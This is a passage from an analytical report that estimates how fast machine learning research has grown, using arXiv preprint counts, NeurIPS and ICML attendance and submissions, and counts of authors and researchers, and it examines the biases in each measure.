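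The close match is partly luck, because the growth rate varied widely in between. The rates also reflect both growth in research and adoption of arXiv, which was probably at a different stage in each period. Still, the deep learning transition did not lastingly raise the growth rate in this series. After 2021, growth fell to 22% a year, and the total for 2025 was well below the 161,000 that the old trend implies.

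The table shows the transition in more detail, with counts of primary papers from January to May of 2005, 2008, 2010, 2011, 2013 and 2025. The counts come from arXiv's yearly pages.

| Year | Computer science papers, January to May | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 516 | |
| 2008 | 1,590 | 46% |
| 2010 | 2,825 | 33% |
| 2011 | 3,016 | 7% |
| 2013 | 6,127 | 43% |
| 2025 | 54,219 | 20% |

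The count doubled between early 2011 and early 2013, but this is weak evidence of an effect of deep learning. AlexNet won its contest only in 2012, so few of the papers posted by May 2013 could have been a response to it. Growth had been just as fast from 2005 to 2008, when deep learning was still a minority interest. The doubling also followed a year of almost no growth, so part of it may have been a recovery, and batch uploads could account for another part.

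Computer science overtook high-energy physics in 2012, when physicists posted over 9,600 papers, so computer scientists must have posted more than that. Computer science submissions therefore grew by at least 33% a year from 2005 to 2012 and by at most 23% a year from 2012 to 2021. This means percentage growth slowed after 2012, the year of AlexNet. Growth after 2015 may have been faster than the 2012–2021 average, but then growth from 2012 to 2015 must have been slower than that average.

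### The tenfold rule

The best-known long series for AI itself comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*. They downloaded all preprints in eight AI-related categories, such as computer vision and robotics, and removed duplicates, so cross-listing does not inflate their totals. This left 117,509 preprints from 1993 to 2019. They report that the yearly number rose roughly tenfold every six years. The corresponding growth rate is

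10^(1/6) − 1 = 46.8%

a year, or a doubling every 1.8 years. If AI preprints had grown at this rate from 1993 to 2019, the series would contain no break at all. Deep learning would have arrived in the middle of a boom that was already under way and left its pace unchanged.

The study's other numbers do not fit steady tenfold growth every six years. Tang and colleagues count 33,396 preprints in 2019, so at that rate there would have been about two in 1994. For roughly that time, they report fewer than 30 a year in one passage and one every 39 hours, or about 225 a year, in another. Average growth from 1994 to 2019 was about 32% or 22% a year, depending on which figure is right.

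The latest year's share of the collection provides a second check on the growth rate. If a series grows at a steady annual rate *g*, the latest year makes up *g*/(1 + *g*) of everything produced so far. Preprints from 2019 made up 28.4% of the collection, which corresponds to growth of about 40% a year. This figure mainly reflects the last several years, because most of the collection is recent. It is close to the rate implied by the tenfold rule and well above both estimates of the long-run average.

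Growth in AI preprints therefore sped up at some point. If the tenfold rule held from 2013 to 2019, there were about 3,300 preprints in 2013, and growth between 1994 and 2013 averaged only 15% or 28% a year, depending on the small counts from the 1990s, when few AI researchers used arXiv. The later acceleration would be dramatic with the lower figure and fairly modest with the higher one.

The date of the change is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues see a sharp rise from 2007 in both highly cited and little-cited AI preprints, and a similar rise in new authors, especially since 2010. They judged those dates only by eye from the curves. According to arXiv, submissions in computer science as a whole also began to ramp up in 2007. AlexNet cannot have caused an acceleration that began that year, and wider use of arXiv is a simpler explanation.

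Tang and colleagues estimate that new AI authors appeared about 175 times as fast in 2019 as in the 1990s, and preprints about 148 times as fast as in 1994. However, they count people as new when they first appear in the arXiv data, so the figures don't separate researchers who were new to the field from those who were only new to arXiv. A professor who had published on neural networks since 1990 and posted a first preprint in 2016 would count as a new author in 2016.

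*Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), which maps links between research concepts in more than 100,000 papers, also describes AI publications as growing exponentially. This description covers only recent years, so it is compatible with any of the four accounts of the transition.

### How both accounts can be partly right

Tang and colleagues cover AI preprints, while arXiv's figures cover all of computer science. When one part of a total grows faster than the other, the total's growth rate rises even if each part grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the total.

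Suppose 20 of every 100 computer science papers are about AI. AI papers grow 47% a year and the others 15%. At first, the total grows by

0.20 · 47% + 0.80 · 15% = 21.4%

a year. After five years, AI makes up 46% of the papers, and the total grows by 29.7% a year. An analyst who looked only at the total would find an acceleration, and could even credit it correctly to AI, although AI had grown at exactly the same rate throughout.

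This effect would explain why arXiv credits the rapid growth after 2015 to the machine learning categories. Those categories only had to be growing faster than the rest and to have become large enough to affect the total, so their growth rate need not have changed suddenly around 2012 or 2015. The actual totals do not follow the example closely, since computer science as a whole grew more slowly after 2012 than before. Growth in the rest of the subject must have slowed considerably while AI grew, perhaps because many researchers outside AI were already posting their papers.

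### Growth in the machine learning categories

arXiv's published report on categories, *Submissions by Category since 2022*, begins too late to show the deep learning transition. Earlier figures have to come from monthly listings, such as *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Jul 2015* and its counterpart for August 2020. The table combines them with the January listings of cs.CV for 2012, 2013, 2021 and 2022.

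| Category | Earlier month | Later month | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| cs.CV | 39 (January 2012) | 67 (January 2013) | 72% |
| cs.CV | 67 (January 2013) | 991 (January 2021) | 40% |
| cs.CV | 991 (January 2021) | 1,140 (January 2022) | 15% |
| cs.LG | 191 (July 2015) | 1,783 (August 2020) | 55% |

Counts for single months are noisy. The 72% growth in computer vision in 2012 comes from a difference of 28 papers, which one active workshop could explain. The longer comparisons are more reliable, although more frequent cross-listing may have raised them too. Computer vision submissions grew about fifteenfold in eight years, and cs.LG submissions about ninefold in five. Together with the AI Index's figure of 45% a year for AI papers from 2015 to 2020, these increases put growth in the main categories at 40% to 55% a year in the second half of the 2010s.

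Growth then slowed sharply. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) finds that new papers in arXiv's machine learning category grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. At that rate, the number of new papers would double every 4.2 years and grow 2.3-fold in five years, compared with ninefold in the five years to 2020.

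Some of the slowdown began with the pandemic. Total submissions to arXiv rose only about 2% in 2021, which arXiv tentatively attributes to the pandemic. Researchers may have had extra time to write in 2020 and then less new data to write about in 2021. The machine learning, vision and language categories still grew that year. A temporary disruption cannot explain why growth in machine learning was still only 18% four years later.

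The fall in annual growth from about 50% to 18% is hard to reconcile with a permanent rise in the growth rate of research effort, at least one as large as the arXiv figures for the late 2010s suggest. It fits a one-time jump better. The spread of preprints would also produce such a fall, because by 2020 posting them may have become so common in machine learning that few researchers were left to start. In that case, the later counts measure the field better than the earlier ones, because they depend less on changes in posting habits. The 18% figure would then be the better estimate of annual growth in machine learning papers, and it is still more than three times the rate for science as a whole.

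It would also be somewhat faster than the 13% to 15% in the database counts of AI journal papers after 2015, but differences in definition could explain a gap that small. The two kinds of evidence differ far less on recent growth than on growth in the late 2010s, as one would expect if adoption of arXiv had inflated its figures and was now nearly complete. One could test this directly by calculating the share of each year's conference papers that had an arXiv preprint.

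### Language models and the count after 2022

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a paper in minutes, so researchers can write more papers without doing more research. The number of papers then becomes a poorer measure of research effort, even if every author posts every paper and nobody cross-lists anything.

Survey papers, which summarise other people's research, are the easiest kind to automate. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the growing number of AI-generated surveys to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. They searched the titles of arXiv's computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 for words such as "survey" and "overview", and found 10,063 papers. The yearly number rose throughout the period, and growth clearly accelerated around 2022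 and 2023, close to ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

They also ran the papers through a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written, and the average score rose after 2022. The number of authors who submitted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators increased every year, and slightly faster in 2022. None of this proves that a particular paper is machine-written, since detectors make mistakes and a popular topic attracts surveys anyway. But the timing and the unusual authors together strongly suggest that language models added to the number of surveys.

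Surveys have a much smaller effect on the total. The 10,063 surveys amount to about 2,000 a year, or about 3% of the 60,989 papers computer science received in 2021. Even if AI alone had doubled the number of surveys in two years, this would have added only one or two percentage points to the annual growth of computer science submissions.

Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024 authors had used language models on over 10% of scientific abstracts. They also cite a detection company's finding that the share of arXiv papers scoring high for AI-generated text rose from about 3.6% in late 2022 to 6.2% at the end of 2023. Many of these authors probably used a chatbot to correct their English in papers they would have written anyway.

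The 10% figure still gives a rough upper limit for the early years. If one paper in ten in 2024 existed only because of a language model, and none did in 2022, the count grew about 5% a year faster than it otherwise would have. Without those papers, Goldsmith-Pinkham's 18% growth rate for machine learning would have been about 12%. The true effect by 2024 was probably much smaller, because the calculation assumes that every paper with signs of AI in its abstract would not have existed without it. However, the calculation also leaves out papers that show no such signs but took less time because a model wrote the code.

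Goldsmith-Pinkham tested whether AI was causing an explosion of papers, and expected the largest effect in machine learning. The growth rate there was the same in 2024–2026 as in 2022–2024. Growth rose moderately for economics papers on arXiv, from 14% to 19% a year, for statistics papers, from 9% to 14%, and for working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, from 5% to 9%. Only economists affiliated with the bureau, a US organisation, can post working papers there. Only SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, showed what Goldsmith-Pinkham considers a clear acceleration, from about 5% to 10%, but its data were the least reliable.

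Goldsmith-Pinkham also notes that dating arXiv papers by their latest revision instead of their first submission creates a false boom. The mistake is easy to make because arXiv keeps every version of a paper. A 2021 paper revised in 2026 then counts as a 2026 paper, so the counts for recent years are too high and those for earlier years too low. The mistake would be serious in AI, since Tang and colleagues found that authors had updated about a third of the preprints from 2019 at least twice.

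The constant 18% growth rate is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in machine-written papers in cs.LG, but weaker evidence that language models had no effect. Growth in machine learning had been falling since the late 2010s and might have kept falling without them. A rise in papers per researcher could have offset slower growth in research effort. Goldsmith-Pinkham notes that AI use is still spreading, so a larger effect may come later. Submissions to machine learning conferences, by contrast, surged in 2026.

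Growth may also have moved to other categories. Computer science as a whole received 3,555 primary papers in January 2020, 4,635 in January 2022 and 8,432 in January 2025. The number grew 14% a year over the first two years and 22% a year over the next three, faster than in cs.LG. Part of the increase must be a recovery from the pandemic. Another part could come from papers on language models whose authors choose cs.CL or cs.AI over cs.LG. A count of cs.LG alone would miss this shift.

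Preprint servers have become stricter, which holds down the number of papers they publish. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) reports that the server, a smaller archive for engineering, declined roughly half of all submissions because of a flood of papers that sounded plausible but made little technical sense. A count of its published papers would therefore leave out many submissions.

arXiv has tightened its rules as well. In computer science, it now lists surveys and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Since surveys were about 3% of computer science papers in the early 2020s, the rule probably lowers the total by a few percent, and by less if many of the papers eventually pass review and appear later. This is a drop in level, with no lasting effect on the growth rate, but it falls in the most recent part of the series.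 An analyst who compares 2024 with 2026 will slightly underestimate how much authors wrote, and an analyst who counts surveys alone could find a collapse that reflects only the new rule.

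## Attendance and submissions at machine learning conferences

Conference attendance is a count of people rather than papers, so an author who writes five papers with a chatbot's help still adds only one to the total. Attendance is a good measure for machine learning because researchers in the field publish much of their most important work at conferences. But it also depends on the venue size, the city and how many people come for reasons other than research.

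### NeurIPS since 2010

NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, began in 1987 and was called NIPS until 2018. The table shows official figures from NeurIPS (2025) and growth rates calculated from them.

| Year | Place | Attendance | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Vancouver | 1,354 | |
| 2011 | Granada | 1,452 | 7% |
| 2012 | Lake Tahoe | 1,676 | 15% |
| 2013 | Lake Tahoe | 1,994 | 19% |
| 2014 | Montreal | 2,581 | 29% |
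| 2015 | Montreal | 3,852 | 49% |
| 2016 | Barcelona | 5,231 | 36% |
| 2017 | Long Beach | 8,008 | 53% |
| 2018 | Montreal | 8,648 | 8% |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | 50% |
| 2020 | Online | 22,823 | 76% |
| 2021 | Online | 17,091 | −25% |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | −10% |
| 2023 | New Orleans | 16,382 | 6% |
| 2024 | Vancouver | 19,756 | 21% |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | 26,382 | 34% |

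The growth rate of attendance rose every year from 2011 to 2015, a clearer acceleration than any of the paper counts show within the deep learning transition. The acceleration was gradual and began before AlexNet could have had much effect. Attendance had already grown by 15% at the 2012 meeting, which took place only about two months after AlexNet's victory. Part of that increase may be a recovery from 2011, if fewer North American researchers travelled to Spain that year.

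Changes of city cannot fully explain the acceleration in NeurIPS attendance, because growth also sped up between consecutive meetings in the same place. Attendance grew 19% between the two meetings at Lake Tahoe and 49% between the first two in Montreal. The later slowdown also appears within a single city, as attendance in Vancouver grew 29% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 9% a year from 2019 to 2024.

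From 2012 to 2019, attendance grew 34% a year on average, doubling every 2.4 years. From 2019 to 2025 it grew 12.5% a year, close to the 11% average of 2010–2012. Attendance seems to have jumped to a higher level over seven years and then returned to about its old growth rate. If it had grown 11% a year from 2012, about 6,700 people would have attended in 2025, a quarter of the actual number. However, the 11% baseline is based on only two years of growth, which is a very short period.

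Recent growth makes this interpretation less secure. Attendance rose 34% in 2025, and *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts it at about 35,000 in 2026, which would be another 33% rise. Nebius, a cloud computing company, published this figure on its blog before two of the three conference sites had opened, so the final count may differ. Two more years of growth at this pace would make the slow growth after 2019 look like an effect of the pandemic.

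### ICML and the jump of 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the field's three major conferences, along with NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 2017 onward.

| Year | Place | Total attendance | In person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sydney | 2,429 | 2,429 |
| 2018 | Stockholm | 5,019 | 5,019 |
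| 2019 | Long Beach | 6,483 | 6,483 |
| 2020 | Online | 10,806 | 0 |
| 2021 | Online | 8,863 | 0 |
| 2022 | Baltimore | 7,103 | 4,893 |
| 2023 | Hawaii | 7,921 | 6,872 |
| 2024 | Vienna | 9,095 | not given |
| 2025 | Vancouver | over 8,000 | over 95% |
| 2026 | Seoul | 22,789 | 20,456 |

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) reports that ICML had about 6,400 attendees in 2019, more than eight times as many as in 2012. Attendance in 2012 was therefore below about 800, and it grew by about 35% a year between 2012 and 2019, almost the same rate as at NeurIPS. This similarity is some evidence that the boom was not limited to one conference, although many of the same people attend both.

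The 2026 figures date from the opening day, 6 July, and ICML warned that they might change. AIhub (2026) quotes a post from the conference the next day that also gives in-person attendance as more than 20,000.

Total attendance at ICML grew by a factor of 2.8 between 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to grow by the same factor, and its largest annual increase in that period was 49%. If a sudden rise in attendance were enough to show a break in research effort, 2026 would be a better candidate than 2012.

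Much of the rise in attendance follows from a rise in accepted papers, since the number of machine learning researchers almost certainly did not triple in that year. The main track had just over 2,600 papers in 2024, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024), and 6,552 in 2026. In both years there were about 3.5 attendees per paper. ICML (2026) also requires at least one registration for each accepted paper, even if nobody travels to present it, so more papers automatically bring more registrations.

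ICML accepted 27.5% of submissions in 2024 and 26.6% in 2026, so the growth in accepted papers came from growth in submissions. Submissions rose from about 9,500 to 24,661, or 61% a year. Over the same period, Goldsmith-Pinkham's count of new machine learning papers on arXiv grew by only 18% a year, so growth in research cannot explain most of the surge at ICML. Authors may have sent ICML a larger share of their work, or papers that they would not have posted as preprints, including some that language models largely wrote.

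### Why submissions can outgrow research

Submission counts avoid some of the problems with attendance figures, because they aren't limited by venue size and don't include recruiters. NeurIPS submissions grew from 6,600 in 2019 (VentureBeat, *AI Weekly NeurIPS proves machine learning at scale is hard*, 2019) to 21,575 in 2025. This is growth of 22% a year, compared with 12.5% for attendance.

Resubmission can inflate these counts. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so more than 16,000 submissions did not get in, and their authors could try ICLR or ICML a few months later. If conferences accept a share *a* of submissions and authors resubmit a share *r* of rejected papers, then *P* new papers eventually produce

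*S* = *P* / (1 − (1 − *a*) · *r*)

submissions. With an acceptance rate of 25%, 100 new papers lead to 160 submissions if authors resubmit half of their rejected papers, and to 250 if they resubmit 80%. Greater persistence alone would raise submissions by more than half without a single additional paper. If resubmission has become more common, submissions have grown faster than research effort. Adding up several conferences makes the problem worse, because the total counts the same paper at each of them.

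New submission limits will soon affect the counts as well. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. A fall in submissions could then be due to the limits alone. The tighter limit applies to newcomers, whom an analyst would most want to count when looking for growth in the field.

### What distorts attendance

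When a conference sells out, attendance is limited by the venue's capacity and understates demand. VentureBeat reports that 9,000 tickets for NeurIPS 2018 sold out in 12 minutes and that the organisers introduced a ticket lottery the next year. Attendance rose 8% in 2018 and 50% in 2019, but interest in machine learning probably grew more steadily. The average annual growth over the two years, 27%, is a better estimate of growth in demand, though it may still be too low because some people who entered the lottery did not get tickets.

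ICML sold out for the first time in 2026. The organisers said they capped registration just below the Seoul venue's legal limit and reserved places for authors and sponsors. Attendance would have grown even more without the cap.

The location effect is clearest at ICML, where attendance more than doubled from Sydney in 2017 to Stockholm in 2018. Sydney is a long and expensive trip for most researchers in Europe and North America, so the 2017 figure was probably unusually low. The official series exaggerates the boom because it starts in that year. Its figures give growth of 63% a year from 2017 to 2019, compared with about 35% a year from 2012 to 2019.

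Online meetings raised attendance because people could take part without travelling. NeurIPS gained almost 10,000 attendees in 2020 and lost more than 7,000 over the next two years. A growth rate that starts in the pandemic is therefore almost meaningless. Attendance at NeurIPS grew 2.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, but 20% a year from 2022 to 2025.

Attendance at hybrid meetings, which people can join in person or online, remains hard to compare with attendance at earlier ones. ICML's total attendance was 10% higher in 2022 than in 2019, but its in-person attendance was 25% lower. Stanford HAI reports that organisers find it difficult to measure online attendance exactly. It also attributes a large spike in ICML attendance in 2021 to the virtual format, although ICML's figures show a peak in 2020 and a fall of 18% in 2021. Counting only people who came in person would avoid these problems.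 By that measure, ICML grew less than 3% a year from 2019 to 2025.

Until recently, satellite sites added little to attendance. In 2025, NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City, which had 463 registrants, less than 2% of the total. The figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online participants add up to 27,329, which is 947 more than the official total, perhaps because some people registered in more than one way.

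In 2026, NeurIPS split the whole conference between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place per accepted paper in the core tracks, sold places to the general public in the order people applied, and drew partly at random from the waiting lists. Three venues can hold more people than one, so some of the growth in attendance in 2026 may come from people a single venue would have turned away.

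Attendees also include recruiters, sponsors, investors and curious engineers. Synced (2017), a technology news site, surveyed almost 100 people at that year's NeurIPS and found that 77% had come to learn about trends in AI, 15% to network and 8% for job opportunities. At that rate, about 640 people at the whole conference would have come for job opportunities, but with a sample of 100 the number could be anywhere from about 330 to 1,200. The three answers add up to 100%, so presenting a paper was apparently not an option, and the survey gives no estimate of the share of attendees who were researchers.

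Only a very large rise in the share of attendees who do no research could explain the boom in attendance. Even if that share had risen from 10% to 30% between 2012 and 2019, the number of researchers at NeurIPS would have grown by 29% a year, compared with 34% if the share had not changed.

Some published figures for NeurIPS count registrations or forecasts instead of attendance. Official attendance in 2018 was 4% below the 9,000 tickets reported by VentureBeat. VentureBeat puts growth in 2019 at 40%, while the official figures give 50%. The AI Index says the conference had grown more than eightfold since 2012, but it used a forecast of 13,500 for 2019. The official figure of 13,000 gives a factor of 7.8.

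The official NeurIPS figures for 2024 and 2025 may not be comparable, because the 2025 figure counts registrants and the earlier ones are listed under "past attendance". If the 2024 figure includes only people who took part, and 4% of registrants did not take part in 2025, attendance grew by 28% that year instead of 34%.

### Did NeurIPS draw people from other conferences?

Attendance at NeurIPS could have grown just because researchers switched from other conferences, without any increase in research effort. The AI Index (2017) interpreted attendance figures partly in this way, as a sign that research had shifted from symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit logic and rules, to machine learning and deep learning. It added that a smaller community still worked on symbolic methods.

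Adding up attendance across several conferences removes the effect of people moving from one to another. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* does this for six of the seven largest AI conferences, leaving out a robotics conference with no data for 2018. The six had 27,396 attendees in total in 2018, and their combined attendance had grown 21% a year since 2011. One line on the page gives 2019 as the end date, but the stated growth factor of 3.76 matches 21% a year only over seven years, which means 2011 to 2018.

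NeurIPS grew by 29% a year over the same period, and its share of the total rose from about 20% to 32%. The other five conferences together grew by about 18% a year, more than three times as fast as science as a whole, though some people may have switched to NeurIPS.

The 21% is probably still too high for the field as a whole, because AI Impacts chose the conferences by their size in 2018, which favours those that had grown most. Six smaller conferences had 4,754 attendees between them in 2018. If these had not grown since 2011, growth for all twelve would have been 15% a year.

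The total also counts a person once for each conference they attend. No source establishes how many people attend more than one, but if the average attendee went to one conference in 2011 and 1.5 in 2018, this alone would add about 6% a year to the growth rate. The number of different people at the six large conferences would then have grown 14% a year, which happens to be close to the growth in AI journal papers after 2015.

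Stanford HAI gives a total of 101,120 attendees for 2025, 26% of them at NeurIPS. Its report's text lists 16 conferences, but the figures in the chart add up to that total only if a seventeenth, the language-processing conference ACL, is included. AI Impacts gives 32,150 attendees for twelve conferences in 2018. Attendance therefore grew 18% a year between the two totals, but this rate is inflated because the 2025 total covers more conferences.

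The total for 2025 includes 7,730 people at ICCV, a computer vision conference held every other year, so comparing the 2025 total with 2024's would exaggerate growth. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) republishes the series and warns that online and hybrid formats make it harder to compare years.

Attendance at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the oldest general AI conferences, fell from 3,015 in 2019 to 2,370 in 2025. Even if all 645 of those people had moved to NeurIPS, they would account for only about 5% of its increase of more than 13,000 attendees over the same period. If NeurIPS drew many people from other conferences, most of them must have come from conferences outside these datasets, such as those in statistics or neuroscience.

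### The 1980s boom and the baseline

AI conferences had also been large in the mid-1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports that the main US conference, run by what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), drew about 5,100 people in 1986, and that IJCAI drew about the same number. The article's abstract dates that IJCAI meeting to 1987, but the correct year is probably 1985, when the organisers planned to stop registration at 5,000 (AAAI, 1985).

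Growth in the mid-1980s was as fast as in the 2010s. Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986) received 817 submissions for the 1986 conference, about twice as many as in 1984, or about 41% growth a year. The association's membership rose from 7,492 to 8,651 in the first quarter of 1985.

A long slump in attendance followed. In 2011, the six large conferences in AI Impacts' data had about 7,300 attendees in total, fewer than the combined total of about 10,000 at AAAI and IJCAI meetings held in different years in the mid-1980s. NeurIPS did not pass AAAI's 1986 attendance until 2016.

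The exact course of the slump is difficult to reconstruct. The AI Index charts attendance back to 1984, but IJCAI took place only every second year until 2014, and the chart fills the gaps with the average attendance of the meetings before and after. A 1986 total from this chart would therefore include thousands of people for IJCAI, which was not held that year. The averages also make it harder to tell when any sudden change occurred.

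Sokolov and Kogan report that around 600 scientists came to the first NeurIPS meeting in 1987, as the boom was ending. From then until 2010, attendance grew by 3.6% a year on average, more slowly than science as a whole. Growth may have been faster in the early years. Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*, a collection of conference data, shows that accepted papers rose from 90 in 1987 to 144 in 1991, or 12.5% a year. If attendance grew as fast as papers until 1991, it grew by less than 2% a year from then until 2010.

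The long-run growth rate depends heavily on the starting point, as the table shows. Each rate measures growth from the starting figure to the 26,382 registrants at NeurIPS in 2025.

| Starting point | Attendance | Growth per year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 1986 | 5,100 | 4.3% |
| NeurIPS, 1987 | 600 | 10.5% |
| NeurIPS, 2010 | 1,354 | 21.9% |

Since its peak in the 1980s, attendance at the field's largest conference has grown more slowly than science as a whole. Much of the increase after 2010 was a recovery, and attendance passed the earlier peak only after 2016. This comparison understates the field's growth, because AI researchers now have many more large conferences to choose from. All tracked conferences together had 101,120 attendees in 2025, about 20 times the attendance at AAAI in 1986, which corresponds to growth of 8% a year. But that rate overstates growth, because it leaves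 out every other conference of the 1980s.

Commerce also contributed a lot to AAAI's 1986 attendance peak. The conference had 110 exhibitors on 80,000 square feet of floor space and accepted only 187 papers. It had 27 attendees per paper, compared with five at NeurIPS in 2025. Both conferences accepted just under a quarter of submissions, so stricter selection doesn't explain the difference. At the NeurIPS ratio, AAAI would have had about 930 attendees. Many of the others probably came to sell or buy AI products, so when that market collapsed, attendance could fall much further than research effort did. The first NeurIPS had fewer than seven attendees per paper, which makes it a better starting point for measuring research effort, although it covered only a small part of AI at the time.

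## Counts of researchers, authors and new PhDs

Counts of papers, preprints and conference tickets only indirectly measure how many people work on machine learning. Analysts have tried to count these people directly by counting the distinct names on AI papers, searching online profiles for people with AI skills, or adding up the PhDs that universities award.

| Method | Who counts | Who is missing |
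|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | Anyone named on at least one paper in the database | Researchers who published nothing, above all company staff |
| Online profiles | People who present themselves as AI specialists | People without a profile, especially outside Western countries |
| Degrees | New graduates of the departments that report | People who trained abroad or in another subject, or have no PhD |

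Company researchers who never publish are the largest gap. An author count leaves them out, and a degree count includes them only in the year they graduate. All three methods also count people rather than researcher-years, the ideal measure of research effort. A professor who spends a tenth of the year on machine learning therefore adds as much to the count as a full-time specialist.

### Authors of AI papers

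*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* counts authors at 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, the longest period covered for any fixed set of conferences. About 111,000 people wrote the 106,622 papers in its data. The yearly number of authors began to climb in 2015 and peaked in 2023.

The peak probably appears because the data stop in the middle of 2024, so the last year lacks NeurIPS, which meets in December, and every other autumn conference. The start of the rise in 2015 is more credible, but it rests on reading a chart by eye, without growth rates or a statistical test. The same study's paper counts for general AI conferences also dip in 2012 because not all of them met that year, which makes growth over the next few years look faster than it was.

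VentureBeat's *Element AI CEO* (2019) reports that Element AI, a Canadian software company, counted 22,400 authors at 21 leading conferences in 2018, up 36% from 2015 and 19% from 2017. Growth averaged 10.8% a year over the three years, but most of the increase came in the last year. The figures imply growth of only about 7% a year from 2015 to 2017.

NeurIPS attendance grew 31% a year between 2015 and 2018, while the number of people who published at the main conferences grew 10.8% a year. This suggests that attendance exaggerates growth in research effort. The number of preprints grew even faster than attendance. Element AI's figures start in 2015, so they can't show whether the number of authors was growing faster than before.

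The arXiv data show much faster growth. Tang and colleagues found 157,856 distinct authors on AI preprints from 1993 to 2019, and 46,097 of them, or 29%, first appeared in 2019. Steady growth of 41% a year in the number of new authors would produce that share. The figure for preprints in the same data is almost the same, 40%. Wider use of arXiv raises both figures, so counting authors instead of papers doesn't remove that bias.

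Only 18,897 authors in the data, about 12%, had more than five AI preprints. The number of these regular contributors might grow at a different rate from the number of all authors, since a booming field attracts many people who write one paper and leave.

### Errors in matching names

Counting distinct authors requires working out which papers belong to the same person. OpenAlex does this with an algorithm that compares names, publication records and citations. The count is too high if the algorithm splits one person's work between two records, for instance after a change of employer or name spelling, and too low if it merges two people with the same name.

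*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* gives an example of a merger, in which several people are combined in one author record. The OpenAlex record for an author named Xiaohong Chen contains 19,030 publications, more than one a day for fifty years. Such cases are rare in the conference data, where more than 88% of authors have an h-index of 29 or less. An h-index of 29 means 29 papers with at least 29 citations each. This check can only catch enormous records, so it would miss a merger of two ordinary researchers who share a name.

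Mistakes in identifying authors are especially common for Chinese names, so a rising share of authors with Chinese names could distort growth rates as well as totals. If counting different people as one author hid 5% of authors at the start of a decade and 20% at the end, measured growth would be about 1.7 percentage points a year too low.

Longer author lists have the opposite effect. At general AI conferences, the average paper had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024, an increase of 3% a year. At web and information retrieval conferences, the average rose from 3.1 to 5.1. Some of the additional authors did work that nobody would have done before. Others may be advisers, engineers or students who would previously have received only thanks in a footnote. In an extreme case from 2022, a computer vision paper on how teams win research competitions listed 100 authors, probably because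 it included all the participants.

### Why worldwide estimates differ tenfold

In December 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that the world had 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and industry practitioners, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* Soon after, Element AI put the number at about 22,000. Both figures could be correct because they describe different groups.

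Element AI searched LinkedIn for people with PhDs. MobileSyrup reports that profiles also had to mention AI, name a specific concept such as deep learning, and list experience with programming tools such as Python or TensorFlow. Tencent's count would include an engineer with a master's degree who applied machine learning every day, but Element AI's would not.

News reports disagree about which PhDs Element AI counted. IndustryWeek says those earned in 2015 or later, while MobileSyrup says 2015 or earlier and explains that Element AI wanted people with several years of work experience. MobileSyrup's version is more plausible because it gives a reason. If it is right, the count excluded almost everyone who had started a PhD because of AlexNet.

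Geography also explains part of the difference. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* notes that LinkedIn is a mostly Western site and that nearly all the conferences Element AI covered were English-speaking and held in the West. The search found fewer researchers in European and Asian countries than in the United States, Britain or Canada, but it is hard to tell how much this ranking reflects LinkedIn's popularity in each country.

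A year later, Element AI (2019) raised its LinkedIn estimate by 66%, from 22,064 to 36,524. Its count of conference authors had risen only 19% in the latest year. The number of trained specialists can hardly have grown by two thirds in a year, given how long training takes. More likely, people added AI to their profiles as the label became valuable. The definition may also have loosened, since the company described the people in the first estimate as researchers with PhDs and those in the second as self-identified data scientists and industry talent.

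Element AI acknowledged that its author count might leave out private labs, think tanks and independent researchers, according to TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*.

Older estimates vary just as much. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Sinick found 260,000 AI authors in Microsoft Academic Search, a figure that probably included everyone who had ever published under that heading. Yet the International Neural Network Society had just over 2,000 members, and the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society had about 7,000. Muehlhauser and Sinick thought paper counts were a better guide to the amount of research than author counts, and did not estimate how fast the number of AI researchers had grown.

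The largest recent figures come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent from papers, datasets and models. This method can find some company researchers who do not write papers. Stanford HAI publishes Zeki's numbers for 2025, which add up to about 523,000 authors and inventors in 21 countries, including 220,520 in the United States. The 21 countries do not include China.

| Estimate | Who counts | People |
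|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2014 | Authors under "artificial intelligence" in Microsoft Academic Search | 260,000 |
| Tencent, 2017 | Researchers and industry practitioners | 200,000–300,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | People with PhDs and AI skills on LinkedIn | 22,064 |
| Element AI, 2018 | Authors at 21 conferences | 22,400 |
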